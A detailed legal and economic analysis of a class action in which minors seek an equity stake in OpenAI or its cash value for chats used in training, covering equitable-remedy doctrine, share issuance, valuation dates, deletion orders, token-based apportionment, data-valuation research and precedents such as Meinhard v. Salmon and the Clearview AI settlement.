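The Ninth Circuit applied this rule strictly in *Sonner v. Premier Nutrition Corp* (2020), according to Justia's summary. The plaintiff wanted $32 million for a class of consumers. She dropped her claim for damages and asked for the same sum as restitution, so that a judge would decide the case instead of a jury. The Ninth Circuit held that a federal court must apply the federal rule on equitable remedies even to claims under California law. She lost the restitution claim as well because she hadn't shown that damages would be inadequate.

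Later rulings have made the rule stricter in some ways. Judge Daniel Bress reviewed them for the Ninth Circuit in *Ruiz v. The Bradford Exchange, Ltd* (2025). In one, a buyer of an off-road vehicle had waited too long to claim damages. The court held that damages had still been an adequate remedy, so he couldn't get restitution instead.

Doe's lawyers will need to address this in the complaint. In 2023, Inside Class Actions' *A Closer Look Equitable Jurisdiction in the Ninth Circuit After Sonner* reported that trial judges disagreed about whether to apply the rule at the start of a case. Schulz (2024), in *Multiple Claims Dismissed from Putative Class Action Involving Cyber Attack*, describes a suit over data storage devices in which the court dismissed an unjust enrichment claim because the plaintiffs hadn't alleged that their legal remedies were inadequate. Bress has since written that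 a plaintiff who doesn't allege this can't use a federal court's equitable powers. The Supreme Court declined to review *Ruiz* in April 2026, as the Ninth Circuit (2026) noted in a later case.

*Rodriguez* shows why plaintiffs shouldn't rely on a low damages award to justify a claim for the defendant's profits. The users asked the jury for $31.15 billion in damages and got about $426 million. They then asked Seeborg for Google's profits, arguing that Google had made much more than the jury awarded. He refused, reasoning that a remedy isn't inadequate merely because a jury awards less than the plaintiffs hoped for.

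He contrasted this with *Clark v. Yodlee*, an earlier data privacy case in which the judge let the plaintiffs' claim for profits go ahead. Those plaintiffs had alleged from the start that the company made money from their data in ways that didn't involve them and wouldn't necessarily lead to damages. Doe can make much the same argument, since her children lost no money.

The wording of her main request could undermine that argument, because the plaintiffs want an equity stake "or the cash value thereof". If cash would do just as well, OpenAI will ask why a court should use its equitable powers.

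A claim for a plain sum of money may avoid the *Sonner* rule. To decide whether restitution was equitable, Seeborg looked at whether the plaintiffs wanted particular funds or property in the defendant's possession. By that test, a claim for the reasonable value of the data looks legal rather than equitable, and a jury could decide it. But OpenAI could argue that this payment is an adequate remedy and ask the judge to reject the constructive trust and the shares. The plaintiffs would have to show that paying a fair price afterwards doesn't deter a company from taking data without permission.

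They are in a stronger position on two other points. In *Calhoun v. Google, LLC* (2026), Judge Gonzalez Rogers dismissed a quasi-contract claim because the plaintiffs hadn't alleged that their contract with Google was invalid. Doe does allege that the contract with OpenAI is invalid. The judge also let the Calhoun plaintiffs' request for a declaration proceed, although it overlapped with their other claims, so OpenAI can't easily get Doe's requests for two declarations dismissed just by calling them duplicative.

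If the plaintiffs lost under *Sonner*, they could refile the case in a California state court. That might help them, since state trial judges generally have to follow *J.R. v. Electronic Arts*, the ruling that helped a minor avoid arbitration. OpenAI could move a class action of this size back to federal court, but under *Ruiz* the federal judge could send it back to state court unless OpenAI gave up its objection that damages are adequate.

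### Making OpenAI issue shares

Federal judges can order a company to perform a specific act and appoint someone else to do it if the company refuses. Courts also enforce contracts to deliver shares in private companies, because the buyer can't get those shares on a stock exchange. But Doe's children never had a contract for shares. Equitable relief in federal court must also stay within "the traditional scope of equity", under a 1945 Supreme Court decision quoted in *Ruiz*. That scope includes a constructive trust over existing shares, but an order to create new shares for people who never bought or earned any would be hard to fit within it.

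OpenAI Group is a Delaware company, so its board has to approve any new shares and what the company receives for them. Its certificate of incorporation also has to authorise enough shares, and if it doesn't, the stockholders have to vote to amend it. Delaware courts treat stock issued without these steps as void, although they can sometimes validate it afterwards. In a settlement, the company would receive a release from the claims, which should be acceptable as payment for the shares. In a contested case, the judge would have to order the directors to act, and stockholders who aren't parties to the lawsuit might also have to vote.

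If OpenAI Group issued enough new shares to give the class 1 percent, the Foundation's stake would fall from the 26 percent it held at the restructuring to 25.74 percent, and Microsoft's from 27 percent to 26.73 percent. At the $852 billion valuation, the class's shares would be worth about $8.5 billion. Paying that amount in cash would cost the same shareholders about as much, since the money would come out of a company they own. Issuing shares would let OpenAI keep its cash, so it might prefer them in a settlement.

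The judge could avoid dilution by ordering the Foundation to hand over some of its own shares. The Foundation has separate rights to appoint OpenAI Group's directors, so it could give up a small block without losing control. But the shares are a charity's assets, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise the Foundation, would probably want a say before it transferred any shares to private individuals.

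Securities law is easier to satisfy in a settlement than after a trial. A company normally has to register shares with the Securities and Exchange Commission before offering them to the public. Section 3(a)(10) of the Securities Act of 1933 makes an exception for shares exchanged for legal claims, if a court holds a hearing that the recipients can attend and finds the terms fair.

Even with this exception, a separate rule on the number of shareholders would apply. A company with more than $10 million in assets generally has to publish regular financial reports once 2,000 people hold a class of its shares, or 500 people who don't qualify as experienced or wealthy investors. Millions of class members would put OpenAI far above either limit. A settlement could avoid the reporting requirement by placing all the shares in one trust, which usually counts as a single holder.

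A trust would also make it easier to include children. Minors can own shares, but a minor who sells them can later cancel the sale, under the same kind of protection that Doe relies on against OpenAI. Brokers therefore want an adult to run the account. Almost every state lets a custodian hold property for a child until an age that is usually between 18 and 21, but setting up millions of custodial accounts for tiny holdings would be impractical. It would be cheaper for a trustee to hold all the shares, sell them when there is a market, and pay the members in cash. The judge would also have to check that the terms were fair to the children, whatever their parents thought.

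### What "cash value" would change

A cash award would avoid most of these difficulties, but the court would have to decide what OpenAI was worth and on what date.

The valuation date could affect the amount more than anything else in the calculation. At the valuations reported for its share sales, 1 percent of OpenAI was worth roughly $290 million in early 2023, $1.6 billion in October 2024, $5 billion in October 2025 and $8.5 billion in March 2026. A child whose messages OpenAI used in 2023 could claim about 29 times as much at the March 2026 valuation as at the early 2023 one.

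OpenAI would argue for a valuation on the date it used each person's data, since courts often value taken property at the time of the taking. A later valuation would also pay a 2023 user for improvements made with other people's work. The plaintiffs would want the date of judgment, by analogy with a constructive trust, which gives the claimant any rise in the property's value. Their position is stronger if the judge has already found them entitled to actual shares, because cash would then replace something they should hold today. Without that finding, the earlier dates seem fairer.

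The form of payment also decides who bears the risk that OpenAI's value falls. If a court awards $8.5 billion in cash and OpenAI loses half its value before paying, the class still gets $8.5 billion, provided OpenAI can afford it. If the class holds shares instead, they lose half their value and the class may be unable to sell them. Choosing shares for a 12-year-old is risky because they would be the better choice only if OpenAI keeps growing.

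OpenAI's shares don't trade on a stock exchange, so experts would have to estimate their value. The obvious starting point is the price investors paid in the latest funding round. But investors in private companies often get extra rights, such as being repaid first if the company is sold, so that price can overstate what ordinary shares are worth. A small holding that the owner can't freely sell is usually worth even less. Experts could also look at prices from employees' share sales, and a stock exchange listing before judgment would remove much of the guesswork.

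### Deleting the data and the models

Deletion isn't among the requests that Bot Mutiny lists, but it is the remedy with the clearest history in cases about children's data.

In 2022 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled a case against WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo over a weight-loss app for children as young as eight. The FTC said the companies had collected children's data without proper notice to parents or parental consent. Hundreds of users had signed up as over 13 and kept their access after changing their birth dates to show they were younger. Doe's daughter was in much the same position when she told ChatGPT she was 12. The companies agreed to pay $1.5 million, delete the data illegally collected from children under 13, and destroy any models or algorithms built with it.

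The FTC obtained similar terms from the education platform Edmodo in 2023. The same year, an order in a case over Amazon's Alexa voice assistant required Amazon to delete inactive child accounts and certain recordings, and barred it from using that data to train its algorithms. The order didn't require Amazon to destroy existing models.

These orders support Doe less than they appear to. The companies agreed to them, so no judge had to impose deletion over an objection. The FTC was also enforcing COPPA, under which Doe can't sue. A regulator is more likely than Doe to get such an order against OpenAI. At least one of the eight states that sued the day after she did, Montana, has brought claims under its own privacy law, according to Bernard and Hendrix.

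Private plaintiffs asked for the same thing in *Rodriguez* and failed. They wanted Google to delete the data and destroy every algorithm, model and service it had created or modified using that data. Seeborg found that they hadn't shown any continuing harm that money couldn't repair. Google had corrected its privacy disclosures after the trial, and he thought the jury's award already covered Google's future use of the data.

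Doe could argue that her case differs from *Rodriguez*, where the data was anonymised, because OpenAI has her daughter's selfies. But an order to destroy every model trained on any minor's messages could cover most of what OpenAI sells. It would also make the plaintiffs' main demand, a stake in OpenAI, worth much less.

A narrower order would be far easier to justify. It could require OpenAI to delete the stored conversations and profiles of Doe's two children and keep that data out of future training, without changing any existing model. This would restore some of the children's privacy, but they would receive no money.

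## Working out how much each person would receive

Bot Mutiny reports that the plaintiffs want the court to divide any equity stake or cash payment in proportion to the number of tokens each child contributed through ChatGPT. Blanco describes the same rule.

The rule alone doesn't determine how much each child would receive. A child who supplied one-millionth of the class's tokens would get one-millionth of the award, which is $5 if the total is $5 million and $50,000 if it is $50 billion. The press accounts don't include a method for setting the total or a definition of a contributed token, and different definitions produce very different counts.

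### A formula and two invented cases

A court could calculate one person's award by multiplying four numbers:

> award = company value × part due to training data × class's share of that data × person's share of the class's tokens

The first three numbers give the total for the class, and dividing that total by the last number gives each person's share. The two hypothetical examples below use the plaintiffs' figure of $1 trillion for OpenAI's value and a class of 10 million people, a round number somewhat below the earlier estimates.

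In the high case, all of OpenAI's value comes from training data, and the class supplied 1 percent of the training tokens. The class would receive 1 percent of $1 trillion, which is $10 billion, or an average of $1,000 per person.

In the low case, users' chats account for 1 percent of OpenAI's value, and minors wrote 5 percent of those chats. That makes the chats worth $10 billion and the minors' share $500 million, or $50 per person.

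| Change to the inputs | High case: total and average | Low case: total and average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | $10 billion, $1,000 | $500 million, $50 |
| OpenAI is worth $852 billion | $8.5 billion, $852 | $426 million, $43 |
| The data accounts for a tenth as much of the value | $1 billion, $100 | $50 million, $5 |
| The class supplied twice as large a share | $20 billion, $2,000 | $1 billion, $100 |
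| The same total goes to 20 million people | $10 billion, $500 | $500 million, $25 |

The formula only multiplies its inputs, so doubling any of them doubles the result, but some inputs are much more uncertain than others. The two figures for OpenAI's value differ by less than a fifth, and the estimates of the class's size differ by less than a factor of two. The estimate of how much of OpenAI's value comes from the data could be wrong by a factor of a hundred, so most of the argument about money would be about that estimate.

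The high case is close to the most the plaintiffs could hope for. It gives no credit to OpenAI's researchers or computers, and it values every token equally, whether it comes from a question about dinner or a medical textbook. The 1 percent figure may also be too high. If OpenAI trained on 20 trillion tokens (another invented figure), the class would have had to supply 200 billion, which is 20,000 tokens or about 15,000 words per person. A regular user could easily write that much, but many members will have tried ChatGPT only a few times.

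If the total is 200 billion tokens, each token would be worth 5 cents in the high case and a quarter of a cent in the low case. A teenager who wrote 300 tokens a day for three years would receive about $16,400 in the high case or $820 in the low case.

### What counts as a contributed token

The natural measure is the number of tokens a child typed. If she sends ten messages of 50 tokens each, the total is 500. Chatbot software normally resends the earlier conversation to the model with each new message, so the model processes her first message ten times, and counting every repetition brings her total to 2,750 tokens. Counting ChatGPT's replies, which are usually longer than the questions, would add more tokens, but OpenAI would object to paying for text that its own model wrote.

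Photos are harder to value because their token count depends on the detail setting. OpenAI's pricing rules for GPT-4o counted a square photo 1,024 pixels wide as 765 tokens at high detail and 85 at low detail. A girl who uploaded a selfie would earn nine times as much for the same picture at high detail as at low detail.

The count also depends on the tokeniser, the software that splits text into tokens. When OpenAI introduced a new tokeniser with GPT-4o in 2024, the company's sample sentence in Hindi went from 90 tokens to 31. Unless the court chose one tokeniser for everybody, a child who wrote a message in Hindi in 2023 would therefore get nearly three times as much as one who wrote the same message in 2025.

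A bigger problem is that a child can write tokens in ChatGPT that are never used to train a model. Someone who turned training off on the first day may have written 100,000 of them. The profiles that the memory feature stores don't change the model either. They might still be worth something to OpenAI if they keep users coming back, but that value has little to do with the length of the conversations. Counting only the tokens that OpenAI used in training would be fairer, but it would require OpenAI's records.

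### Why more tokens don't mean more value

Xu, Luo and colleagues tested whether token count predicts how useful data is (*Utility-Aware Data Pricing*, 2026). They took three public datasets, covering general instructions, mathematics and computer code, and split the examples from each into four batches. They removed one batch at a time, retrained a small model and measured how much its score fell. The batches' rankings by token count and by usefulness were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.007 (1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation). In a separate test, copying noisy text many times moved it up the rankings based on quantity.

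This is weak evidence on its own, because Xu and colleagues used only 12 training examples from each dataset and their model was a simple classifier, not a language model. But developers routinely remove duplicates and low-quality text before training, so they already act as if quantity were a bad guide. Under a simple count, a child who pasted the same story into ChatGPT a hundred times would receive a hundred times as much as a child who pasted it once, even though OpenAI would probably have kept only one copy.

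The mismatch is clearest in preference training, where developers use people's reactions to teach a model which answers are better. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) sampled 10,000 user replies to answers in WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. It found that 82 percent expressed no opinion of the answer, 17 percent were negative (for example, pointing out a mistake) and 1 percent were positive. A short correction such as "that's the wrong year" may therefore be more useful to OpenAI than a new request many times as long.

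Peng and colleagues extracted about 186,000 usable examples from the full collection and used them to train a model to score answers. In roughly 572 of the examples, users had complained when the chatbot correctly refused a sensitive request, and the researchers changed the labels. Without those changes, the model's accuracy at preferring proper refusals fell from 90.4 to 28.5 percent, though it became better at approving harmless answers. Doe's lawyers could cite this as proof that 0.3 percent of the data can greatly affect a model. OpenAI would point out that the users' feedback did harm until the researchers corrected it.

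In another experiment, they compared datasets of equal size, one of which came from ten times as many users as the other, and the data from more users consistently produced better models. This helps the class, because millions of children provide that kind of variety. But it undermines the class's formula, because a child who wrote five messages adds one more person to the data, just like a child who wrote five thousand. The finding therefore supports paying part of the award equally per person.

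OpenAI could cite other research to argue that feedback from chats is worth little. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), a stronger model answered questions that had drawn negative feedback, both with and without seeing the feedback. The answers written with the feedback won only 44 percent of comparisons when the scoring model took the feedback into account, and 9 percent when it didn't. Developers can also use the children's messages only as prompts. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), researchers kept only the users' messages from WildChat and had another model write new answers. One method produced 64 answers for each prompt. The developer's model writes most of the text in such a process.

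### Measuring what OpenAI would lose without the data

The most direct alternative to counting tokens is to train one model on all the data and a second in the same way without the disputed data, then give both the same tests. The difference in their scores is the disputed data's contribution. An economist would then have to estimate how much revenue or company value depends on that difference, which is probably harder.

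Full retraining is expensive, so researchers have used indirect tests for large models, according to *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution* (2026). Norway's government has considered the direct method anyway. Its culture ministry asked the National Library for a data-driven report to help design a compensation scheme for authors, and *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (2024) describes a first attempt to compare models trained with and without copyrighted works.

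OpenAI would probably rely on an experiment that found almost no loss in test scores when websites were left out of the training data. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, removed every page from websites that blocked AI companies' crawlers, which was 8 percent of the tokens in a large web dataset. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. The model trained on everything averaged 42.5 percent on ten standard tests, and the model trained without those websites averaged 42.8 percent. Also removing 1,158 news publishers, which cut about 4 percent more tokens, gave an average of 42.6 percent.

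If removing 8 percent of the data makes no difference, it is hard to justify paying $10 billion for 1 percent, but the result only partly applies to *Doe*. Fan and colleagues think that removing the news sites did little harm partly because other sites republish the same facts, whereas nobody republishes a child's private chats. They also found that removing medical publishers reduced medical knowledge, so a model can get worse in one area even if its average performance barely changes. Without the children's chats, a model might be worse at understanding how children phrase questions, which would matter to a product such as ChatGPT for Teens. The models in the study were also tiny by OpenAI's standards, and the researchers removed web pages rather than conversations.

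Removing one child's chats would almost certainly have no detectable effect on the model. On the figures above, an average member supplied one token in every billion. Retraining the model from a different random starting point would change it more than leaving out her chats. Removing all users' chats could have a much larger effect, because OpenAI would lose its main record of what people ask and where ChatGPT disappoints them.

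OpenAI would measure each child's contribution separately, get zero each time, and conclude that it owes the class nothing. That reasoning doesn't hold in general, because a bank employee who takes one cent from each of 10 million accounts has taken $100,000, even if no customer notices. Doe's lawyers would insist on measuring the contribution of the class as a whole.

Even if the class is measured as a group, the proper comparison is with a ChatGPT that lost only the minors' chats, because OpenAI could lawfully have kept training on adults' chats. If adults ask much the same things, that ChatGPT might be nearly as good as the real one. I think this is OpenAI's best argument on the amount, because it resembles the comparison Judge Seeborg wanted in *Rodriguez*, between what Google earned and what it would have earned without the data.

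### Shapley values

Economists use the Shapley value to share credit when contributions overlap. Each contributor's share is the amount they add when they join the others, averaged over every possible order of joining. Xu and colleagues list the properties that make it attractive as a fair rule: the shares add up to the whole, equal contributors get equal amounts, someone who adds nothing gets nothing, and values for separate tasks can be added together.

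An imaginary company has three sources of data: web text, adults' chats and minors' chats. Web text alone produces a model worth $60 billion. Adding either set of chats, or both, raises that to $90 billion, because the model learns the same things from each. Chats without web text are worth nothing. The three sources can be added in six orders, and the amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Order of arrival | Web text adds | Adults' chats add | Minors' chats add |
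| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Web, adults, minors | 60 | 30 | 0 |
| Web, minors, adults | 60 | 0 | 30 |
| Adults, web, minors | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Adults, minors, web | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Minors, web, adults | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Minors, adults, web | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 80 | 5 | 5 |

Under the removal test, the minors' chats are worth nothing because the adults' chats can replace them. The adults' chats are also worth nothing under this test, yet removing both sets would cost $30 billion. The Shapley value avoids this absurd result by giving each set $5 billion, which is also better for Doe than zero.

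However, the answer depends on how an expert groups the data. Suppose minors wrote 5 percent of the chats, and an expert divides the chats into 20 equal groups, one of them the minors'. A group adds the full $30 billion if the web text comes first and that group comes second, and adds nothing in any other order. The chance of that order is 1 in 420, so regrouping alone cuts the minors' value from $5 billion to about $71 million. The two sides would surely hire experts who grouped the data differently, and I don't see an obviously correct choice.

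The other difficulty is the amount of computation. Three sources have 8 possible combinations, each of which needs a value, and 30 sources have more than a billion. Researchers therefore use samples and shortcuts. Xu and colleagues used 64 random orders, and In-Run Data Shapley estimates the values during a single training run. *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025) treats whole datasets of preferences as the contributors, which keeps the number of contributors manageable.

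According to *Compensation Design* (2026), Parallel, a startup building a search engine for AI agents, already estimates each source's Shapley value to decide what to pay publishers when agents use their work. This is easier than dividing the credit for a trained model, because an agent's answer draws on a limited number of sources.

### Estimating influence without retraining

Influence functions estimate how removing a training example would change a model, without removing it. During training, each example moves the model's parameters in a particular direction. An analyst takes an answer from the finished model and works out which direction would have made that answer more likely. Examples that moved the parameters in that direction get high scores. More careful versions also correct for how sensitive the model is to changes in different directions.

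In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether high scores go to the right examples. They trained small models on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens, then trained matching models without the sentences that showed a certain grammatical pattern or fact. If only the full model learned the pattern or fact, the removed sentences had taught it. Among the ten sentences each method ranked highest, the best result was 86 percent correct on one grammatical pattern but 30 percent on another. On facts, no method got above 35 percent. Many of the incorrect sentences were still indirectly relevant, such as those that mentioned Paris but not France.

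Sindlinger and colleagues warn that errors of this kind could lead to unfair compensation. They also note that the underlying goal, predicting the effect of removing one example, can miss the combined effect of a group of examples. This is a serious limitation for Doe, whose case is about a group of millions.

Tracing what a model learned to particular documents is even harder when many documents repeat the same information. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on invented facts, so they knew which documents contained each one. A popular method called TRAK found about 90 percent of the right documents when each fact appeared in only one document, but fewer than 10 percent when each fact appeared in 50 documents in different words. Children's chats are very repetitive in this way, since thousands of children ask about the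 same homework.

They traced part of the problem to averaging. The useful evidence in a document was often in just a few tokens, and standard methods diluted it by averaging over all of them. Keeping only the highest-scoring tokens raised the share of the right documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points, so the methods may improve a good deal before any trial in *Doe*. But even a good ranking of documents doesn't show how much each one is worth, and *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence scores only weakly matched what happened when researchers gave the data more or less weight.

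A company that pays according to influence can also reduce what it owes by training the model further. In *FU-AUTHOR*, Keating, Torp and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on 20 books and treated 15 of them as written by authors entitled to payment. At first the authors received 72 cents of every dollar. The researchers then trained the model further on the authors' books while making it unlearn the other five. The authors' share fell to 26 cents when influence was measured with TRAK and to 60 cents with another method, although an AI judge found the model's output more recognisably like the source books than before. However, the model's accuracy at predicting the authors' text fell from 68 to 48 percent.

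OpenAI trained its existing models before anyone proposed paying these children based on their influence on the models, so it had no reason to manipulate the scores. But it has released many models since 2022, and ordinary training could shift the scores between versions. A court would need to decide which version to examine before either side knew the results.

Scoring groups instead of individuals might help. *What's a Credit Worth?* (2026) proposes paying musicians according to the influence of their whole catalogue rather than of each song. In *Doe*, an expert could score all the minors' chats together to set the total, then use a simpler method to divide it.

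### Prices from deals for other data

A court could avoid model testing by asking what OpenAI would have paid for a licence. In 2024, Google reportedly agreed to pay Reddit about $60 million a year for access to its users' posts. Reddit had around 17 billion posts and comments at the time. If they averaged 40 tokens each, which is a guess, Google paid less than one-hundredth of a cent per token per year. At that price, the class's 200 billion tokens would cost about $18 million a year, or less than $2 per person.

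The same year, HarperCollins offered some of its authors a deal worth $5,000 per book for three years of AI training, split equally between author and publisher. An 80,000-word book has about 107,000 tokens, so the price is nearly 5 cents a token. Applying that rate to the class gives $9.4 billion, more than 500 times the result from Reddit.

The two prices show how easily experts could disagree. Reddit's is probably the better guide, because its users, like ChatGPT's, write short, informal messages in enormous quantities, while a publisher sells small amounts of edited text. Doe's lawyers would answer that Reddit's posts were already public and that no sensible parent would sell a daughter's worries about her skin for that price. Those are good reasons to reject the price as compensation for lost privacy, but they don't show that the data was worth more to OpenAI.

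Another approach is to use labour costs. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (2025) estimates that paying people to write the training data would cost over $10 billion for each of many recent models, and describes this estimate as conservative. If the class wrote 1 percent of such a dataset, its work would be worth $100 million, or $10 per member. This measures the effort of writing, but most children wrote to get help with something, not to produce training data.

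### Who has to prove apportionment

Apportionment means separating the part of a gain that the wrong caused from the part that had other causes. Under section 51 of the *Restatement (Third)*, plaintiffs who seek a wrongdoer's profits must offer evidence that allows at least a reasonable approximation of the wrongful gain. The defendant then bears the remaining risk of uncertainty about the net profit.

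Copyright law divides the burden of proof in a similar way. The owner proves the infringer's gross revenue, and the infringer proves its costs and the part of the profit that came from other things. But the Ninth Circuit requires owners to connect the revenue they claim to the infringement. In *Polar Bear Productions v. Timex* (2004), Timex had kept using kayaking footage after its licence ended. The court accepted that a jury could connect the footage to sales at trade shows where Timex displayed it. It rejected a claim to part of the higher prices Timex could charge because of its brand, because the evidence didn't connect those prices to the footage. A claim to a percentage of OpenAI's valuation looks more like the claim about the brand.

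Courts reached different results in two old patent cases where the gains hadn't been separated. In *Garretson v. Clark* (1884), the inventor of an improved mop head recovered only a token sum because he hadn't shown how much of the profit came from his improvement rather than the rest of the mop. In *Westinghouse v. Wagner* (1912), which involved an invention that formed part of an electrical transformer, the Supreme Court held that if the patent owner proves that some profit came from the invention and that separating it is impossible, the infringer must bear the consequences.

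To be in Westinghouse's position, Doe's lawyers need to prove that the children's data produced some gain. The Supreme Court drew the same line for damages in *Story Parchment v. Paterson* (1931), which held that a wrongdoer can't avoid damages just because the amount is uncertain, but that the plaintiff has to show there was a loss. The removal test matters because, if a ChatGPT without minors' chats would have been just as successful, OpenAI can say it is uncertain whether it gained anything, and the favourable rule doesn't apply.

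Even when the rule applies, courts have used it with some restraint. In the case about MGM's film, experts put the stolen play's contribution at 5 to 12 percent of the profits. The appeal court chose 20 percent, about 1.7 to 4 times the experts' figures, so that any error would favour the playwrights. If the evidence in *Doe* supported the low case of $500 million, applying the same multiples would give about $830 million to $2 billion, still far below the high case. A judge would also have less reason to be generous if OpenAI had honestly believed that it had permission.

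Missing records could change the burden of proof in practice. In the English case of *Armory v. Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy took a jewel he had found to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones. The judge told the jury to assume the stones were of the finest quality unless the goldsmith produced them. Doe's lawyers could ask for a similar instruction if OpenAI can't show which chats it trained on. Under today's federal rules, however, routine deletion wouldn't be enough. A judge can tell a jury to assume that lost electronic records were unfavourable to the company only if it lost them on purpose to keep them from the other side.

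The plaintiffs may be able to use averages to work out each member's share. In *Tyson Foods v. Bouaphakeo* (2016), workers at a pork plant wanted pay for the time they spent putting on and taking off protective gear, which their employer hadn't recorded. An expert timed 744 examples on video, and the Supreme Court let the workers rely on the average times. An expert in *Doe* could similarly sample accounts to estimate how many tokens reached a training dataset.

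OpenAI has less reason to care how the members split a fixed sum. If each person received $50, counting every child's tokens exactly might cost more than the accuracy is worth, so a settlement would more likely pay everyone the same amount, or a few fixed amounts based on how long each person had used ChatGPT.

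## What courts have done with similar demands

The awards in those examples are invented. As of 5 December 2026, no court appears to have given an AI company's users equity over training data. No such award is in news coverage, law firms' reports or published opinions, though these could omit a sealed settlement, a private arbitration or an unreported order, especially outside the United States.

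Courts have dealt with parts of the demand in other cases, but their rulings differ in how much they show. An order after a contested judgment shows that a court can impose a remedy on a defendant who objects. When a judge approves a class settlement, the defendant has already agreed to the deal, and the judge decides only whether it is fair to the class. A ruling that lets a claim proceed shows even less, because the plaintiff can still lose.

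### Ordered after judgment

Doe's lawyers can cite at least one famous case in which a court made a defendant give up part of a company. In 1902 Walter Salmon took a 20-year lease on the Hotel Bristol in Manhattan, and Morton Meinhard put up half the money to convert the building in return for a share of the profits. Salmon ran the business. In January 1922, with less than four months left on the lease, the landowner offered Salmon a new lease that also covered neighbouring land and could last up to 80 years. Salmon signed it through his company, Midpoint Realty, without telling Meinhard.

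In *Meinhard v. Salmon* (1928), New York's highest court held by four votes to three that Salmon had broken the duty of loyalty that partners in a joint venture owe each other. It gave Meinhard half of Midpoint's shares, with one extra share for Salmon so that he kept control.

The part of *Meinhard* most useful to Doe is how the courts set the percentage. The referee who first heard the case gave Meinhard only 25 percent, reasoning that he should get half of the value that came from the old hotel site. The appeal courts rejected that limit and gave him half of the whole lease, along with half of its obligations. OpenAI will argue that most of its value came from things other than children's chats, but *Meinhard* shows that a court can refuse to deduct value from other sources when the defendant has behaved badly enough.

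But Meinhard had a contract that made him Salmon's partner and entitled him to profits. No child who clicked "Continue" had a comparable contract, and OpenAI owed its users no partner's duty to tell them about business opportunities. A constructive trust doesn't always require such a duty, but Meinhard's claim to the new lease depended on it. Midpoint was also easy to divide, since Salmon owned it and it existed to hold that lease.

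When courts have ordered technology companies to pay their users, they have more often awarded ordinary damages. The best recent example is *Rodriguez v. Google*, a case about app activity data. The jury's verdict in September 2025 covered about 98 million people. The award was $425.7 million (Bloomberg Law, *Google Stuck With $425.7 Million Verdict in Privacy-Switch Case*, 2026), or a little over $4 per person.

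At the same rate, a class of 10 million ChatGPT users would get about $43 million, less than a tenth of the low case in the previous section. A jury might well award more, because the children's messages are more sensitive than app activity. But the plaintiffs in *Rodriguez* had asked for about 73 times what the jury awarded, so jurors in this case could also award far less than the plaintiffs demand.

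Google also tried to break up the class after the trial, arguing that each user's claim depended on individual evidence. Judge Richard Seeborg refused in January 2026. He thought the users' main theory, that it was offensive to collect data after promising not to, was "perfectly susceptible to collective proof". According to Courthouse News, he traced Google's argument to a few stray comments by one witness. This part of *Rodriguez* helps Doe, whose case also rests on something OpenAI did to everyone in the same way, but it helps less with the families who knew about the training and didn't mind.

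### Approved in a settlement: Clearview AI

The settlement closest to what Doe wants involved Clearview AI. The company collected billions of photos from public websites and recorded the geometry of each face, so that a customer such as a police force could upload a photo of a stranger and find other pictures of the same person. After the New York Times described the business in January 2020, people in several states sued, and eleven of the cases ended up before Judge Sharon Johnson Coleman in Chicago.

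The rights of the plaintiffs suing Clearview depended on where they lived. An Illinois law on biometric data let residents claim $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. Californians, New Yorkers and Virginians had to rely on laws that weren't written for facial recognition. Everyone else had only a claim for unjust enrichment and a request for a declaration, which is close to what Doe has. The plaintiffs also asked the court to put Clearview's gains into a common fund or a constructive trust.

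The class took a stake in Clearview because the company couldn't afford to pay in cash. Coleman sets out the history in *In re Clearview AI, Inc., Consumer Privacy Litigation* (2025), from the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois. Settlement talks failed in 2022 because the plaintiffs wanted a large payment. When talks resumed in February 2023, both sides agreed from the start that the class would need a meaningful share of the company. The mediator, a retired judge who had seen Clearview's accounts, thought a trial might bankrupt it. Some lenders had security over its technology, so they would have been paid first and the class might have got nothing.

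The parties reached 23 percent by bargaining, not by calculating what the photos had contributed. A larger stake might have driven away the investors Clearview needed, and a smaller one would have been too little for the claims the class was giving up.

**How the stake would turn into cash.** The class would never have held actual shares. It would have had a right to a payment equal to 23 percent of Clearview, measured as of September 2023 and diluted along with the founders' holdings if the company later sold new shares. Any one of four events could have produced the money:

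- Clearview sells shares to the public for the first time.
- Clearview merges with another company, or someone buys it.
- The settlement master, a retired magistrate judge acting for the class, sells the right to an outside investor.
- The settlement master demands 17 percent of the revenue Clearview has earned since the court's final approval. The deadline for this was 30 September 2027.

Clearview was worth an estimated $225 million in January 2024, which made the stake worth $51.75 million. The lawyers were to take 39.1 percent of any proceeds. The settlement administrator expected between 65,000 and 125,000 valid claims, so at that valuation the average claimant would have received roughly $250 to $485, before smaller deductions. Each claimant from Illinois would get ten shares of the fund, each from California, New York or Virginia would get five, and anyone else would get one.

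Twenty-two states and the District of Columbia opposed the Clearview settlement. They objected that it did nothing to stop Clearview from using people's faces, that nobody knew what the company was worth or whether the class would be paid, and that the lawyers' share was too high. The group included California and Delaware, whose attorneys general supervise OpenAI Foundation, and Doe's home state of Hawaii. On appeal, according to Bloomberg Law's *Clearview AI Biometric Deal Faces Renewed Pushback From States* (2025), the states said the settlement should at least let everyone in the nationwide class opt out of Clearview's database.

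Sixteen class members objected too. One wrote that she wanted the behaviour to stop and did not want "a tiny fraction of the profits from it". Some of Doe's class would probably feel the same about OpenAI shares, whose value would depend partly on how much the company earned from future users.

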